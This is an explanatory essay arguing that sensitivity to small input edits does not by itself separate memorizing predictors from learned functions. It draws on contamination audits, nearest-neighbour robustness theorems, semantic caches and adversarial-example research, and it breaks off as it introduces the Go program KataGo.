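# Sensitivity to small input changes as evidence of a lookup table rather than a learned function

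## What the test claims and what each kind of predictor should do

Perturbation testing checks how a machine-learning system arrives at its answers. The tester takes items that the system answers correctly, makes a small edit to each and scores the system again. Many evaluators read a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the system stored the answers instead of learning to work them out. They usually suspect contamination, meaning that the training data included test items or close variants of them. The method is popular for testing commercial language models because it does not require access to the training data, which AI companies seldom disclose.

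In an example multiple-choice word problem, Maria buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 9 pencils away. How many does she have left? The options are (A) 12, (B) 39, (C) 48 and (D) 51, and the correct answer is B.

A tester can change the name, so that Oksana buys the pencils, and the answer is still 39, option B. A tester can also reorder the options, moving 39 from B to D. Or the tester can change the numbers and have Maria buy 5 boxes, in which case the same multiplication and subtraction give 51.

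Evaluators often call all of these edits "perturbations", but the correct response differs between them. Renaming is an answer-preserving edit, which leaves the correct answer the same. Changing the numbers is an answer-changing edit, which keeps the method of solution but alters the problem's meaning and its correct answer. A predictor that repeats its earlier correct output will therefore be right after a renaming but wrong after a change of numbers. Reordering the options falls between the two, because the correct quantity is still 39 but its letter is no longer B. A predictor that stored the letter will now pick whichever option has moved into that slot, such as 12, while one that stored "39" with the question will still be right.

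A lookup table stores input-answer pairs and returns the stored answer when an input matches. A learned function computes its answer from features of the input, so it also works on inputs it never stored. For the pencil problem, the table stores the text and the number 39, while the learned function computes something equivalent to 4 × 12 − 9.

"Memorizer" is the wider term, covering any predictor whose success on an item depends on having stored that item, whether the matching is exact or approximate. A nearest-neighbour classifier is a memorizer that matches approximately, since it returns the answer of the stored example closest to the input. A language model can be a memorizer on one item and compute the answer to another.

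### The Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), an audit of contamination in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, states that if familiarity with the wording inflates a score, accuracy should fall as the wording becomes less like the training text.

In *Memorization or Interpolation?*, Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2025) give a more specific version, which they named the Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if a model has memorized a data point, its performance on a given task will be highly sensitive to small changes in the input. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) focus more on how performance declines. It drops abruptly under small edits when the model has memorized the content, but gradually as the edits grow when the model has understood it.

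Both papers illustrate this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had to continue a Shakespeare poem and a news text published after the model's release, each with random bit flips in the input. Performance on the poem dropped sharply once the rate of flips passed about 2%, while performance on the news text declined steadily.

To turn that shape into a number, the tester raises the strength of the edit in steps, collects several outputs at each step, and takes the largest drop between neighbouring steps:

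sensitivity(X) = max over k of (P_k − P_{k+1})

Here P_k is the average performance on item X at edit strength k. A model whose performance falls from 1.0 to 0 in five equal steps has a sensitivity of 0.2. If performance stays at 1.0 and then drops to 0 in a single step, the sensitivity is 1.0. In the 2025 paper, an item counts as memorized when its sensitivity exceeds a threshold, which the tester sets using texts known to be outside the training data.

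Djiré and colleagues (2026) define a perturbation as small if it would not change a human's response to the question, because a person would ignore it or fail to notice it. By this definition, replacing Maria with Oksana is a small edit, but adding a fifth box is not, even if it changes only a few characters. The 2026 version of the hypothesis therefore applies to renaming and paraphrase, and a test that changes the numbers needs a separate argument.

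The threshold rule also makes a logical error. The hypothesis is that memorized items are sensitive to small changes, but the rule infers that sensitive items were memorized, which does not follow. The 2026 paper accepts this and gives two possible causes of high sensitivity, memorization and knowledge gaps. A knowledge gap means that the model has had too little exposure to the patterns needed for the edited versions.

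The forward direction also has an exception. Djiré and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to tolerate noise around an item that is duplicated very heavily in its training data. The model would still fail abruptly, but only on edits larger than those the test uses.

### Predictions for five predictors

The table below gives the expected behaviour of five idealised predictors that all score well on the original test. "Normalising" means rewriting every input into a standard form before looking it up, for instance by replacing each name with a placeholder. "Fresh items" are comparable problems that the predictor cannot have seen. A lookup table that finds no match must guess or give a default answer, which counts here as a failure.

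| Predictor | Renaming | Changed numbers | Fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match table | Fails, since no stored input matches | Fails; the old answer appears only by chance | Fails |
| Table that normalises its keys first | Correct, if the normalising removes names | Fails; returns the old answer if the normalising removes numbers too | Fails |
| Nearest-neighbour memorizer | Correct, while the original remains the closest stored item | Returns the old answer | Returns another item's answer, usually wrong |
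| Robust learned function | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Fragile learned function | Fails on some items | Fails on some items, with scattered wrong answers | Correct in familiar wording; the same edits cause similar losses |

Two of the three memorizers pass the renaming test. For nearest-neighbour rules, one can even prove that no edit below a certain size can alter the prediction. Keeping accuracy after renaming therefore shows little more than that a predictor is not an exact-match table.

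*Reveree* (2026) tested language-model agents on reverse-engineering challenges, in which the solver must extract a secret string, the flag, from a program. It gave each model only challenges that the model had already solved, with their names and descriptions changed. On the picoCTF collection, whose flags the models can recall from the descriptions alone, solve rates changed by at most 5 points. On the NYU-CTF collection, where recall was minimal, solve rates dropped. The plain inference predicts the opposite, with the larger drop on picoCTF. The edits may not account for all of the NYU-CTF drop, because an agent that solved a hard challenge once will not necessarily solve it again, even unedited.

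The exact-match table can also be confused with the fragile learned function, because the two can look alike after renaming. This kind of fragility is well documented in language models. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe earlier experiments in which putting a prompt into lower case, or altering the spaces between its fields, changed the responses dramatically. They model this sensitivity as a type of generalization error in which the language model has overfitted to particular strings of words, so it can answer "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and a paraphrase of it differently. Such a model may still have learned a good deal about how to answer these questions.

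Suppose a predictor solves 90 of 100 problems, but only 60 after the names in them are changed. It may have stored 30 word for word and computed the other 60. Or it may have computed all 90 and failed on 30 of them after the change because the new names were unfamiliar. The two accuracy figures fit both explanations equally well.

A tester can distinguish the two predictors by giving them fresh problems in ordinary wording. The partial table, which relied on 30 stored items, should solve about 60 in 100, and the fragile learner about 90. If the tester then changes the names in the fresh problems, the partial table should stay near 60, while the fragile learner should fall to 60, as it did before. Applying the same edits to comparable items that the model cannot have seen is called a fresh-item control.

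A drop is evidence of memorization only if memorizers are more likely to show it than other predictors are. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a drop if the predictor is a memorizer divided by its probability if the predictor is not. Under the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking formulated and *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases, data support one hypothesis over another whenever this ratio exceeds 1.

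The threshold rule of Djiré and colleagues flagged over 20% of the texts on which they had repeatedly trained a small open model, Pythia, and about 2% of unseen texts. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly ten, although the rule missed most of the trained texts. Hacking himself later objected that a likelihood ratio of a given size does not represent the same strength of evidence in every application, so a ratio from text completion should not simply be carried over to word problems.

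### Old-answer errors

When a problem's numbers are changed, a tester can look at which wrong answers come back as well as how many. A predictor makes an old-answer error when it gives the original item's answer to an edited item that has a different correct answer. If the problem is edited so that Maria buys 5 boxes, 39 is an old-answer error. An accuracy score treats 39 the same as other wrong answers, such as 12 and 48, but only 39 suggests that the predictor is answering the original problem. A nearest-neighbour memorizer will give the old answer almost every time and a fragile learner only occasionally, even where their accuracy is the same. An exact-match table finds no match for the edited problem and has no particular tendency to return 39, so the absence of old answers does not rule out such a table.

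Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this contrast in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They reasoned that a memorizer should keep its old answer when one number changes and may fail on a paraphrase, whereas a model that reasons should adapt to the new number and handle the paraphrase. Sensitivity to a paraphrase therefore suggests memorization, as does insensitivity to a new number.

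The researchers tested three models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on grade-school mathematics in 11 languages. For each model, they kept only the problems it could solve without written reasoning, since recall and silent computation are hardest to tell apart in these cases. They then slightly raised one number in each problem. Without written reasoning, the models gave the original answer to roughly 30% of the edited problems. Written reasoning lowered that share, from 32% to 20% for the largest model in English.

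These figures are upper bounds. About 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. The scoring also counted a match if any of ten attempts at a problem gave the original answer, which makes the share larger than the rate for a single attempt.

Other counts vary widely. *LastingBench* (2025) rewrote reading-comprehension questions to contradict the originals, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions from the HotpotQA dataset. However, the accompanying passages usually still contain the old answer, so a model that misreads the question can give that answer without having memorized the item.

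*GeoLaux* (2025) changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems and found that the models' accuracy did not change significantly and that they almost never gave the original answers. It concludes that the models were reasoning and that the dataset is free from leakage. The evidence for reasoning is good, but the test cannot rule out leakage, because a model may compute the answer to a problem even if that problem was in its training data.

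A predictor can also give the old answer by chance. When the pencil problem has 5 boxes, a predictor that picks at random among the three wrong options will choose 39 a third of the time. Any report that counts old-answer errors should therefore include the rate expected by chance.

*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic but not the numbers in its problems, then counts the answers that would have been correct under the ordinary rules. Models gave such answers more often than chance would explain. However, this count can mislead. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model tested, the rate of ordinary-arithmetic answers peaked when the prompt contained 32 worked examples. Its formatting errors were also lowest at that point, at 22.4%, down from 64.0% with no examples. More of its output was readable, so there were more answers of every kind to count.

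A model can give the original answer to a changed problem far more often than chance would predict without having stored that answer. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rewrote 279 hard competition problems in two ways, one that kept the original solution method and one that made it fail, changing the answer in both. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the version where the method fails, the three present in a set order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle seat must now also present second, which happens one time in three, so the answer is 1/36.

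Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1/12. In its written solution, it treated the new condition as "all three sit together" and then followed the original argument. It was right in half of 20 repeated trials, and 30% of its mistakes were of this type.

Huang and colleagues then inspected the cases in which models gave the original answer to a method-breaking version. Only one response, from the small model Gemma 2 9B, repeated the response to the original problem. In the other cases, the models had ignored or misunderstood the changed condition. The researchers call this a new form of memorization, in which a model stores a technique and applies it blindly. But under the definition above, a technique that also solves problems the model never stored is a learned function, even when the model applies it to a problem it does not fit.

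## Why a memorizer can be robust to small edits

An exact-match table fails as soon as one character changes. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define a classifier's robustness radius at an input as the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, so a smaller edit cannot change the prediction. The radius is zero for an exact-match table but can be large for a memorizer that matches more loosely.

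### Normalising the key

A programmer can make an exact-match table pass many small-edit tests without giving it any ability to solve problems. The program normalises every question, both stored and incoming, and uses the normalised text as the table's key.

Three rules would be enough for a lookup program to handle small edits to the pencil problem. The program puts the text into lower case, replaces the first personal name with "person1", and sorts the options by size. It uses the result as a key and stores the answer under it as "39", with no letter. If a tester changes Maria to Oksana, types the question in capitals and moves 39 from B to D, the program produces the same key, finds 39, checks which letter is now beside it and answers D. It passes all three edits without multiplying 4 by 12. The rules do contain the knowledge that names and option order do not matter in word problems,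 but the programmer supplied it, and it does not help the program solve a new problem about crayons.

For computer code, the equivalent tool already exists. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (Maziarz, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) presents a hash that ignores the names of local variables. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a longer text and can use as a key. With this method, a function that adds 7 to its input gets the same hash whether the input is called x or y. Renaming a variable defined outside the expression still changes the hash, because it can change what the code does. The method is fast, with a running time that grows as n(log n)² for an expression with n parts. *Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence* (2024) describes a related method that takes the surrounding code into account and runs in time n log n. One use for it is removing duplicates from very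 large datasets. Neither team set out to build a memorizer, but a lookup table with such keys would return the same output after any consistent renaming of local variables.

No key can handle every answer-preserving edit to code. The expressions 3 + x + 4 and x + 7 always have the same value, but a hash that ignores only names treats them as different. As Maziarz and colleagues note, deciding whether two expressions always have the same value is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Any key that a program can compute will therefore either separate some equivalent expressions or merge some that are not equivalent. A tester can exploit this by choosing edits the table's programmer did not foresee.

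A table can normalise numeric inputs by rounding, which means dividing their range into cells and storing one answer per cell. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, show that a small edit can still change the table's answer even when the classes are far apart. In their example, inputs lie between 0 and 1, with all positive examples below 0.25 and all negative ones above 0.5. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives an example, so the table gives its default answer there, "negative". It therefore labels 0.24 positive and 0.26 negative, although the closest negative example is at about 0.5. A nearest-neighbour classifier with plenty of stored examples would label 0.26 positive and switch to negative only at about 0.375, halfway between the classes.

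### The nearest-neighbour guarantee

Hagai and Weiss (2024) turned this observation into a theorem in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*. If the nearest stored example with the right answer is at distance d from the test item, and the nearest one with a wrong answer is at distance d + δ, then no edit smaller than δ/2 can change the prediction.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let e be the distance that the edit moves the item.

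- The edited item is at most d + e from the right example, because one can go back to the original item and continue from there.
- The edited item is at least d + δ − e from every wrong example. If one were closer, the route from the original item through the edited one would reach it in less than d + δ.

The right example is therefore still the nearer one whenever

d + e < d + δ − e, which is the same as e < δ/2.

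If the item is 2 away from the right example and 5 away from the nearest wrong one, then δ is 3 and the guaranteed radius is 1.5. After an edit of size 1.4, the right example is at most 3.4 away and every wrong one is at least 3.6 away. An edit of size 1.5 can produce a tie at 3.5, but only if it moves the item directly away from the right example and towards the nearest wrong one. In most other directions, the item can move further before the answer changes.

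Contamination is the most favourable case for the memorizer. If the test item is already stored, d is zero and the radius is half the distance to the nearest stored item with a different answer. If that distance is 5, the radius is 2.5.

Hagai and Weiss wrote about images, but the argument holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. For text, one such distance is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one question into another. If a stored word problem is 20 word changes away from the nearest stored problem with a different answer, a nearest-neighbour memorizer will return the same answer after any edit of up to nine words, which is more words than most renaming tests change.

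### Tests on images

Hagai and Weiss also compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with neural networks trained to resist small edits, mainly using TRADES, a form of adversarial training. At each step, TRADES searches for a slightly altered version of a training image that changes the network's output, then adjusts the network so that both versions get the same output.

The experiments covered 135 two-class problems, such as dog against frog, with 45 from each of three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). An attacker could alter each image within one of two fixed limits. The first limited the change in any single pixel, and TRADES normally trained against this kind of attack. The second limited the Euclidean size of the whole change, which allows larger changes to a few pixels. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent,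 on the 45 CIFAR-10 problems, with the TRADES settings tuned separately for each problem.

| Images and attack | Nearest neighbour | Ordinary network | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, no attack | 75.1 | 86.0 | 92.7 |
| Test images, per-pixel limit | 58.8 | 32.5 | 73.4 |
| Test images, whole-image limit | 53.0 | 13.5 | 27.9 |
| Stored images, per-pixel limit | 100 | 32.5 | 74.6 |
| Stored images, whole-image limit | 100 | 13.5 | 29.3 |

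The memorizer made no errors on its stored images under either attack. On test images, TRADES did better against the attack it had trained on and worse against the other. The pattern was more extreme on MNIST, where accuracy on test images under the whole-image limit was 85% for nearest neighbour and below 1% for TRADES.

Under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 86% to 13.5%, while that of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which only looks up stored images, fell from 75% to 53%. A tester who took a collapse under small edits as a sign of memorization would therefore mistake the network for the memorizer. These attacks are harsher than renaming a character in a word problem, because the attacker searches for the most damaging change. The comparison also slightly favours the networks, because Hagai and Weiss could calculate the memorizer's accuracy under attack exactly but could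 test the networks only with the attacks they could find. A better attack would lower the networks' figures.

In a second experiment, Hagai and Weiss took 69 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers. Nearest neighbour beat almost all of them under the whole-image limit. On stored images, it also beat almost all of them under the per-pixel limit, even though the models had been trained against that attack. These results describe the models available in 2024. They do not recommend classifying images by comparing raw pixels, because its accuracy on unedited images is too low.

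### How far apart the classes are

The guarantee is only useful if δ is large compared with the edits. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between the closest training images from different classes in four image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Usual size of edit in robustness research | Ratio |
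|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

After setting aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, Yang and colleagues summarise the separation between classes as 3 to 7 times the usual edit. That range fits the first three datasets, but their figures for Restricted ImageNet give a much larger ratio. For a stored item, the theorem requires the distance between classes to be more than twice the size of the edit, and all four datasets meet that condition. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the same distance would therefore keep its answer on every remaining training image after such an edit.

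A memorizer can be inaccurate on new images even when the classes are well separated. Separation ensures that a new image is far from stored images of the wrong class, but the nearest stored image of the right class may be just as far away, which is why accuracy on unedited CIFAR-10 test images was only 75%. This problem does not arise for a contaminated test item, because the memorizer has stored a copy of it.

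The guarantee disappears where classes overlap. Wang and colleagues studied regions in which the same input can have either of two labels. As the number of stored examples grows, examples with both labels appear ever closer to every point in such a region, so the robustness radius of a nearest-neighbour classifier shrinks towards zero. Its accuracy can still be fairly high. If the best possible classifier misclassifies 10% of inputs, a nearest-neighbour classifier with unlimited data misclassifies 18%. Taking a vote among many neighbours can restore robustness. Wang and colleagues proved this when the number of neighbours grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of stored examples, which they consider too many to be practical. They left open whether fewer would be enough.

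Exam questions normally have one correct answer, so they do not overlap in this sense, but near-copies can cause a similar problem. Suppose a memorizer has stored the pencil problem with 4 boxes (answer 39) and also with 5 boxes (answer 51). The two texts are one word apart, so the guaranteed radius is half a word, which covers no edit. The memorizer still answers correctly when the name changes, because the version with Oksana is one word away from the 4-box problem and two from the 5-box problem. If the tester instead writes "four" for "4", the new text is one word away from both, and the memorizer has to guess. A benchmark that produces many numerical variants from one template may therefore be harder to memorize robustly than one whose questions are all different.

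### Robust memorization in neural networks

Neural networks do not keep a list of examples to compare with the input, so the nearest-neighbour theorem does not apply to them directly. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network can memorize robustly. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a label drawn at random from the ten classes. No rule connects the images to these labels, so a network can score well on the training images only by memorizing each image's label.

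A large network trained with TRADES on randomly labeled images reached nearly 100% accuracy on those images, both unedited and under attack. Edits of up to 8/255 per pixel seldom changed its answers, even though it could only memorize each image's label. Another standard adversarial training method, PGD-AT, failed to fit the random labels at all, although the two methods perform similarly with true labels.

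Dong and colleagues traced the difference to the order of learning. TRADES includes the unedited images in its objective, so the network memorizes those first and then extends each answer to slightly edited versions of the image. PGD-AT trains only on the attacked versions, which makes the training signal unstable when the labels are random. When they started PGD-AT on unedited images and shifted gradually to attacked ones, it memorized the random labels too. Whether a memorizing network resists small edits therefore depends partly on its training method. Training a language model on paraphrases of the test items could have a similar effect.

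Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, asked how large a network must be to memorize in this way. The network stores N examples, each a list of d numbers, and must give each example's label to every input within a radius μ of it. Because μ matters relative to the spacing of the data, they define the robustness ratio ρ = μ/ε, where ε is half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. If the closest such pair is 5 apart, then ε is 2.5, and a radius of 1 gives ρ = 0.4. The ratio must stay below 1, because at 1 the regions around two differently labelled examples would touch.

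Their upper bounds give a sufficient number of parameters. The table omits constants, logarithms and a small term for the connections to the input.

| Robustness ratio ρ | Parameters that suffice | Range of ρ when N = 10,000 and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | Up to 0.000002 |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) | 0.000002 to 0.02 |
| Above 1/(5√d) | N·d²·ρ⁴ | Above 0.02 |

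In the middle range, the network may still err on an arbitrarily small part of the region around each example.

Any network that can memorize an arbitrary set of N examples needs about √N parameters, even without robustness. When ρ is in the smallest range, adding robustness does not change this order of magnitude, because the network can work like the rounding table. Its first layer compresses the data to about log N dimensions while keeping the examples apart. The next layers lay a grid over the compressed data and number the cells, and the rest of the network stores a label for each occupied cell. If the region around an example fits inside one cell, every input in that region gets the same label, so storing the region takes no more room than storing the single point. Kim and colleagues show that for small enough ρ, the grid can always be positioned so that no region touches an edge, which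 avoids the failure that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri found.

With 10,000 examples and 100 dimensions, the range that requires no increase in network size ends at only two millionths of ε. For larger regions, the network has to keep more dimensions so that regions with different labels don't overlap, and the size it needs rises steeply.

For d = 100, the bound N·d²·ρ⁴ works out as follows:

- At ρ = 0.1, it is N × 10,000 × 0.0001, which is N.
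- At ρ = 0.5, it is N × 10,000 × 0.0625, which is 625N.

With 10,000 stored examples, that is an increase from about 10,000 parameters to 6.25 million. The true requirement may be much lower. The lower bound that Kim and colleagues proved is only about 2,700 parameters for the same 10,000 examples at ρ = 0.5, again ignoring constants, and nobody has yet closed the gap. The network's width, the number of units in its largest layer, is a smaller obstacle. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) proved in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* that width needs to grow only with the logarithm of N to keep the radius from shrinking as N grows.

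A network can need far more parameters to be robust on new inputs than on the examples it has stored. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that roughly N·d parameters are enough for robustness around N stored examples of dimension d, provided the edits are smaller than a quarter of the distance between the classes. For robustness on new inputs, the number can grow exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes. This is a worst-case result, and the exponent is smaller for data with a simpler underlying structure. A network can therefore be large enough to resist small edits to every item it has memorized but too small to resist them on new inputs. A test that edits only training items would not reveal this.

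### When the edit changes the answer

The nearest-neighbour guarantee is that the prediction stays the same, whether or not it is still correct. In the example with distances 2 and 5, the memorizer keeps its answer after any edit smaller than 1.5. If such an edit changes the correct answer, the memorizer always makes an old-answer error.

Software that stores language model replies shows this failure in practice. To save money, companies keep a cache, a table of earlier requests and responses, and call the model only when the cache has no match. An exact cache matches only identical text, while a semantic cache accepts any stored request that is similar enough to the new one, which makes it a nearest-neighbour memorizer with a cut-off.

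In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses*, Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues (2025) compared an exact cache with a semantic cache, GPTCache, on 10,000 shopping requests that shared one sentence pattern but differed in the item and price limit. The correct response was the item and price in the request. The exact cache never found a match. GPTCache found a match for 91% of the requests, but every response it returned was wrong because it belonged to a different purchase.

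The researchers' own system, GenCache, groups similar requests, has a language model write a short program that extracts the item and price, and stores that program instead of the responses. GenCache answered 98% of the requests from its cache, and about 98% of those answers were correct. The stored program is a learned function in the sense used here because it works on requests that GenCache never stored, although its developers call the system a cache.

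Making the semantic cache stricter does not solve the problem in general. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on attacks against such caches, explains that any cut-off loose enough to accept a request that needs the stored answer will also accept a request that needs a new answer, if the latter is at least as similar to the stored request. This overlap occurs often, because adding a condition to a question can change the answer while hardly affecting the similarity score. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work in which the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily. In the pencil problem, changing 4 boxes to 5 alters one word, while a thorough paraphrase might alter 15. A memorizer that compares wording and is loose enough to recognise the paraphrase will also return 39 for the 5-box version.

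Old-answer errors can also come from a learned function that never stored the item. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits until people read them as different digits. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They tested such images on a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. When the researchers made the edits by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human readers on only 12% of the images, because its training had made it ignore changes that turn one digit into another.

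Tramèr and colleagues also proved a limit on nearest-neighbour matching. They call a distance aligned with a task if inputs with the same answer are always closer to each other than to inputs with a different answer. With such a distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier would solve the whole task using one stored example of each answer, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the task. An aligned distance would have to place the pencil problem with 5 boxes next to a stored problem whose answer is 51, which requires working out that the answer is 51.

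## Why a learned function can be fragile

Small edits can also break a predictor that has stored no answers, and how easily they do so depends on how the edit is chosen. A tester may make an ordinary edit, such as changing a name in a word problem, or a random one, such as adding a typo at an arbitrary spot. An attacker searches through many possible edits for one that makes the predictor fail. That edit is called a worst-case edit, and the altered input is called an adversarial example.

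### A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker shifts every input by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the total by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so all 1,000 lower it by 1.

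Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule. If n inputs have weights of average size m and each input shifts by ε, the score can move by

ε · m · n

Each input changes by at most ε, but the combined effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, n. Functions of many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, are therefore especially sensitive to small changes.

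Such a classifier can still be very accurate on new items. Suppose each input averages 0.01 in the direction of its weight for class A and 0.01 in the opposite direction for class B, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.1. One input alone identifies the class only 54% of the time. The score, which combines all 1,000 inputs, averages +1 for class A and −1 for class B with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. The classifier has learned a general rule based on many weak signals, and small edits can reverse all of them at once.

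| Change to each of the 1,000 inputs | Average score, class A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 up or down at random | +1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 in the worst direction | 0 | 50% |
| 0.02 in the worst direction | −1 | 0.1% |

Random shifts do almost no harm because they mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. The worst-case effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the random effect grows only with the square root of that number, so the gap widens as inputs are added.

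Goodfellow and colleagues showed the worst-case effect on real images. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range between blank and ink, in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. People can still read such digits easily.

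They also tested whether training on random changes protects a neural network against worst-case ones. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of digits altered by worst-case changes. Training on digits with random noise of the same size lowered that error rate only to 86.2%, while training on worst-case digits lowered it to 17.9%.

The linear explanation shows that an accurate function of many inputs can be fragile, but it does not fully describe how deep networks fail. It assumes that a network behaves like a single linear function between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the network switched between many linear functions along the way, more than it did in a random direction.

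### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that image classifiers are fragile because of what they learn from the data. They define a feature f as any number computed from the input x. With the two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class, and robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst allowed edit δ to each input:

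- useful: the average of y · f(x) is above zero
- robust: the average of the smallest value of y · f(x + δ) is above zero

In the linear example, every input is a useful feature because its product with y and the sign of its weight averages 0.01. An edit of 0.02 can lower that average to −0.01, so the feature is not robust to edits of that size. Ordinary training optimizes a classifier only to predict well, so it does not steer the classifier away from such features.

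To test whether networks use them, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. They picked a new class for each training image, made a tiny worst-case edit so that an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog but now carried the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images it had never seen.

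| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Edited images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Edited images, each class always swapped for the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed swap gives the stronger evidence because it always pairs what a person sees in a training image with the wrong label. If dogs are always labelled "cat", a network that learned the visible shape of a dog would call every test dog a cat. A nearest-neighbour memorizer would fail too whenever the closest stored image to a test dog was another dog. Yet the network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. It can only have done so by learning patterns that the tiny edits introduced and that also occur in unedited images.

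Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy on both normal and attacked images, so removing the fragile features from the data removed much of the network's fragility.

Their mathematical model shows why an edit that looks small to a tester may have a large effect on the classifier. When two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points and the inputs are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each input by the distance between the class averages divided by the input's variance. If the averages are equally far apart on two inputs, but one input has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 1, the first gets 100 times the weight. A change of 0.2 to the first input is therefore serious, even though the same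 change to the second would be negligible.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not work through useful features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful in their own right, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained on labelled images. For perturbation testing, this dispute matters less than the test accuracy. A network that uses fragile features to label unseen images correctly is a learned function, even though small edits break it.

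### When the answer should change

For some tasks, a correct predictor must change its output after the smallest possible edit to the input. The parity of a bit string is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The string 10110 has three 1s, so its parity is 1. Changing any one bit makes the number of 1s even and the parity 0. No function can be more sensitive than parity, yet a short program can compute it for strings of any length, keeping one bit in memory as it reads the string.

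A table listing the parity of every 20-bit string would need 1,048,576 rows. It would give the same outputs as the program that computes parity, so measuring sensitivity could not distinguish them. A nearest-neighbour memorizer, by contrast, is stable but gives wrong answers. If the closest stored string differs from the new one by one bit, the memorizer returns the stored string's parity, which is always wrong for the new string.

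Changing a bit therefore changes the correct answer, as changing a number in a word problem does, but the edit behind an adversarial image leaves the correct answer the same. A tester who measures only how often the output changes can't tell a correct response from an error.

### The Go program KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. It has around 10^170 legal positions, far more than any table could hold. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, and each position it examines counts as a "visit". With about 64 visits per move, it plays at a superhuman level.

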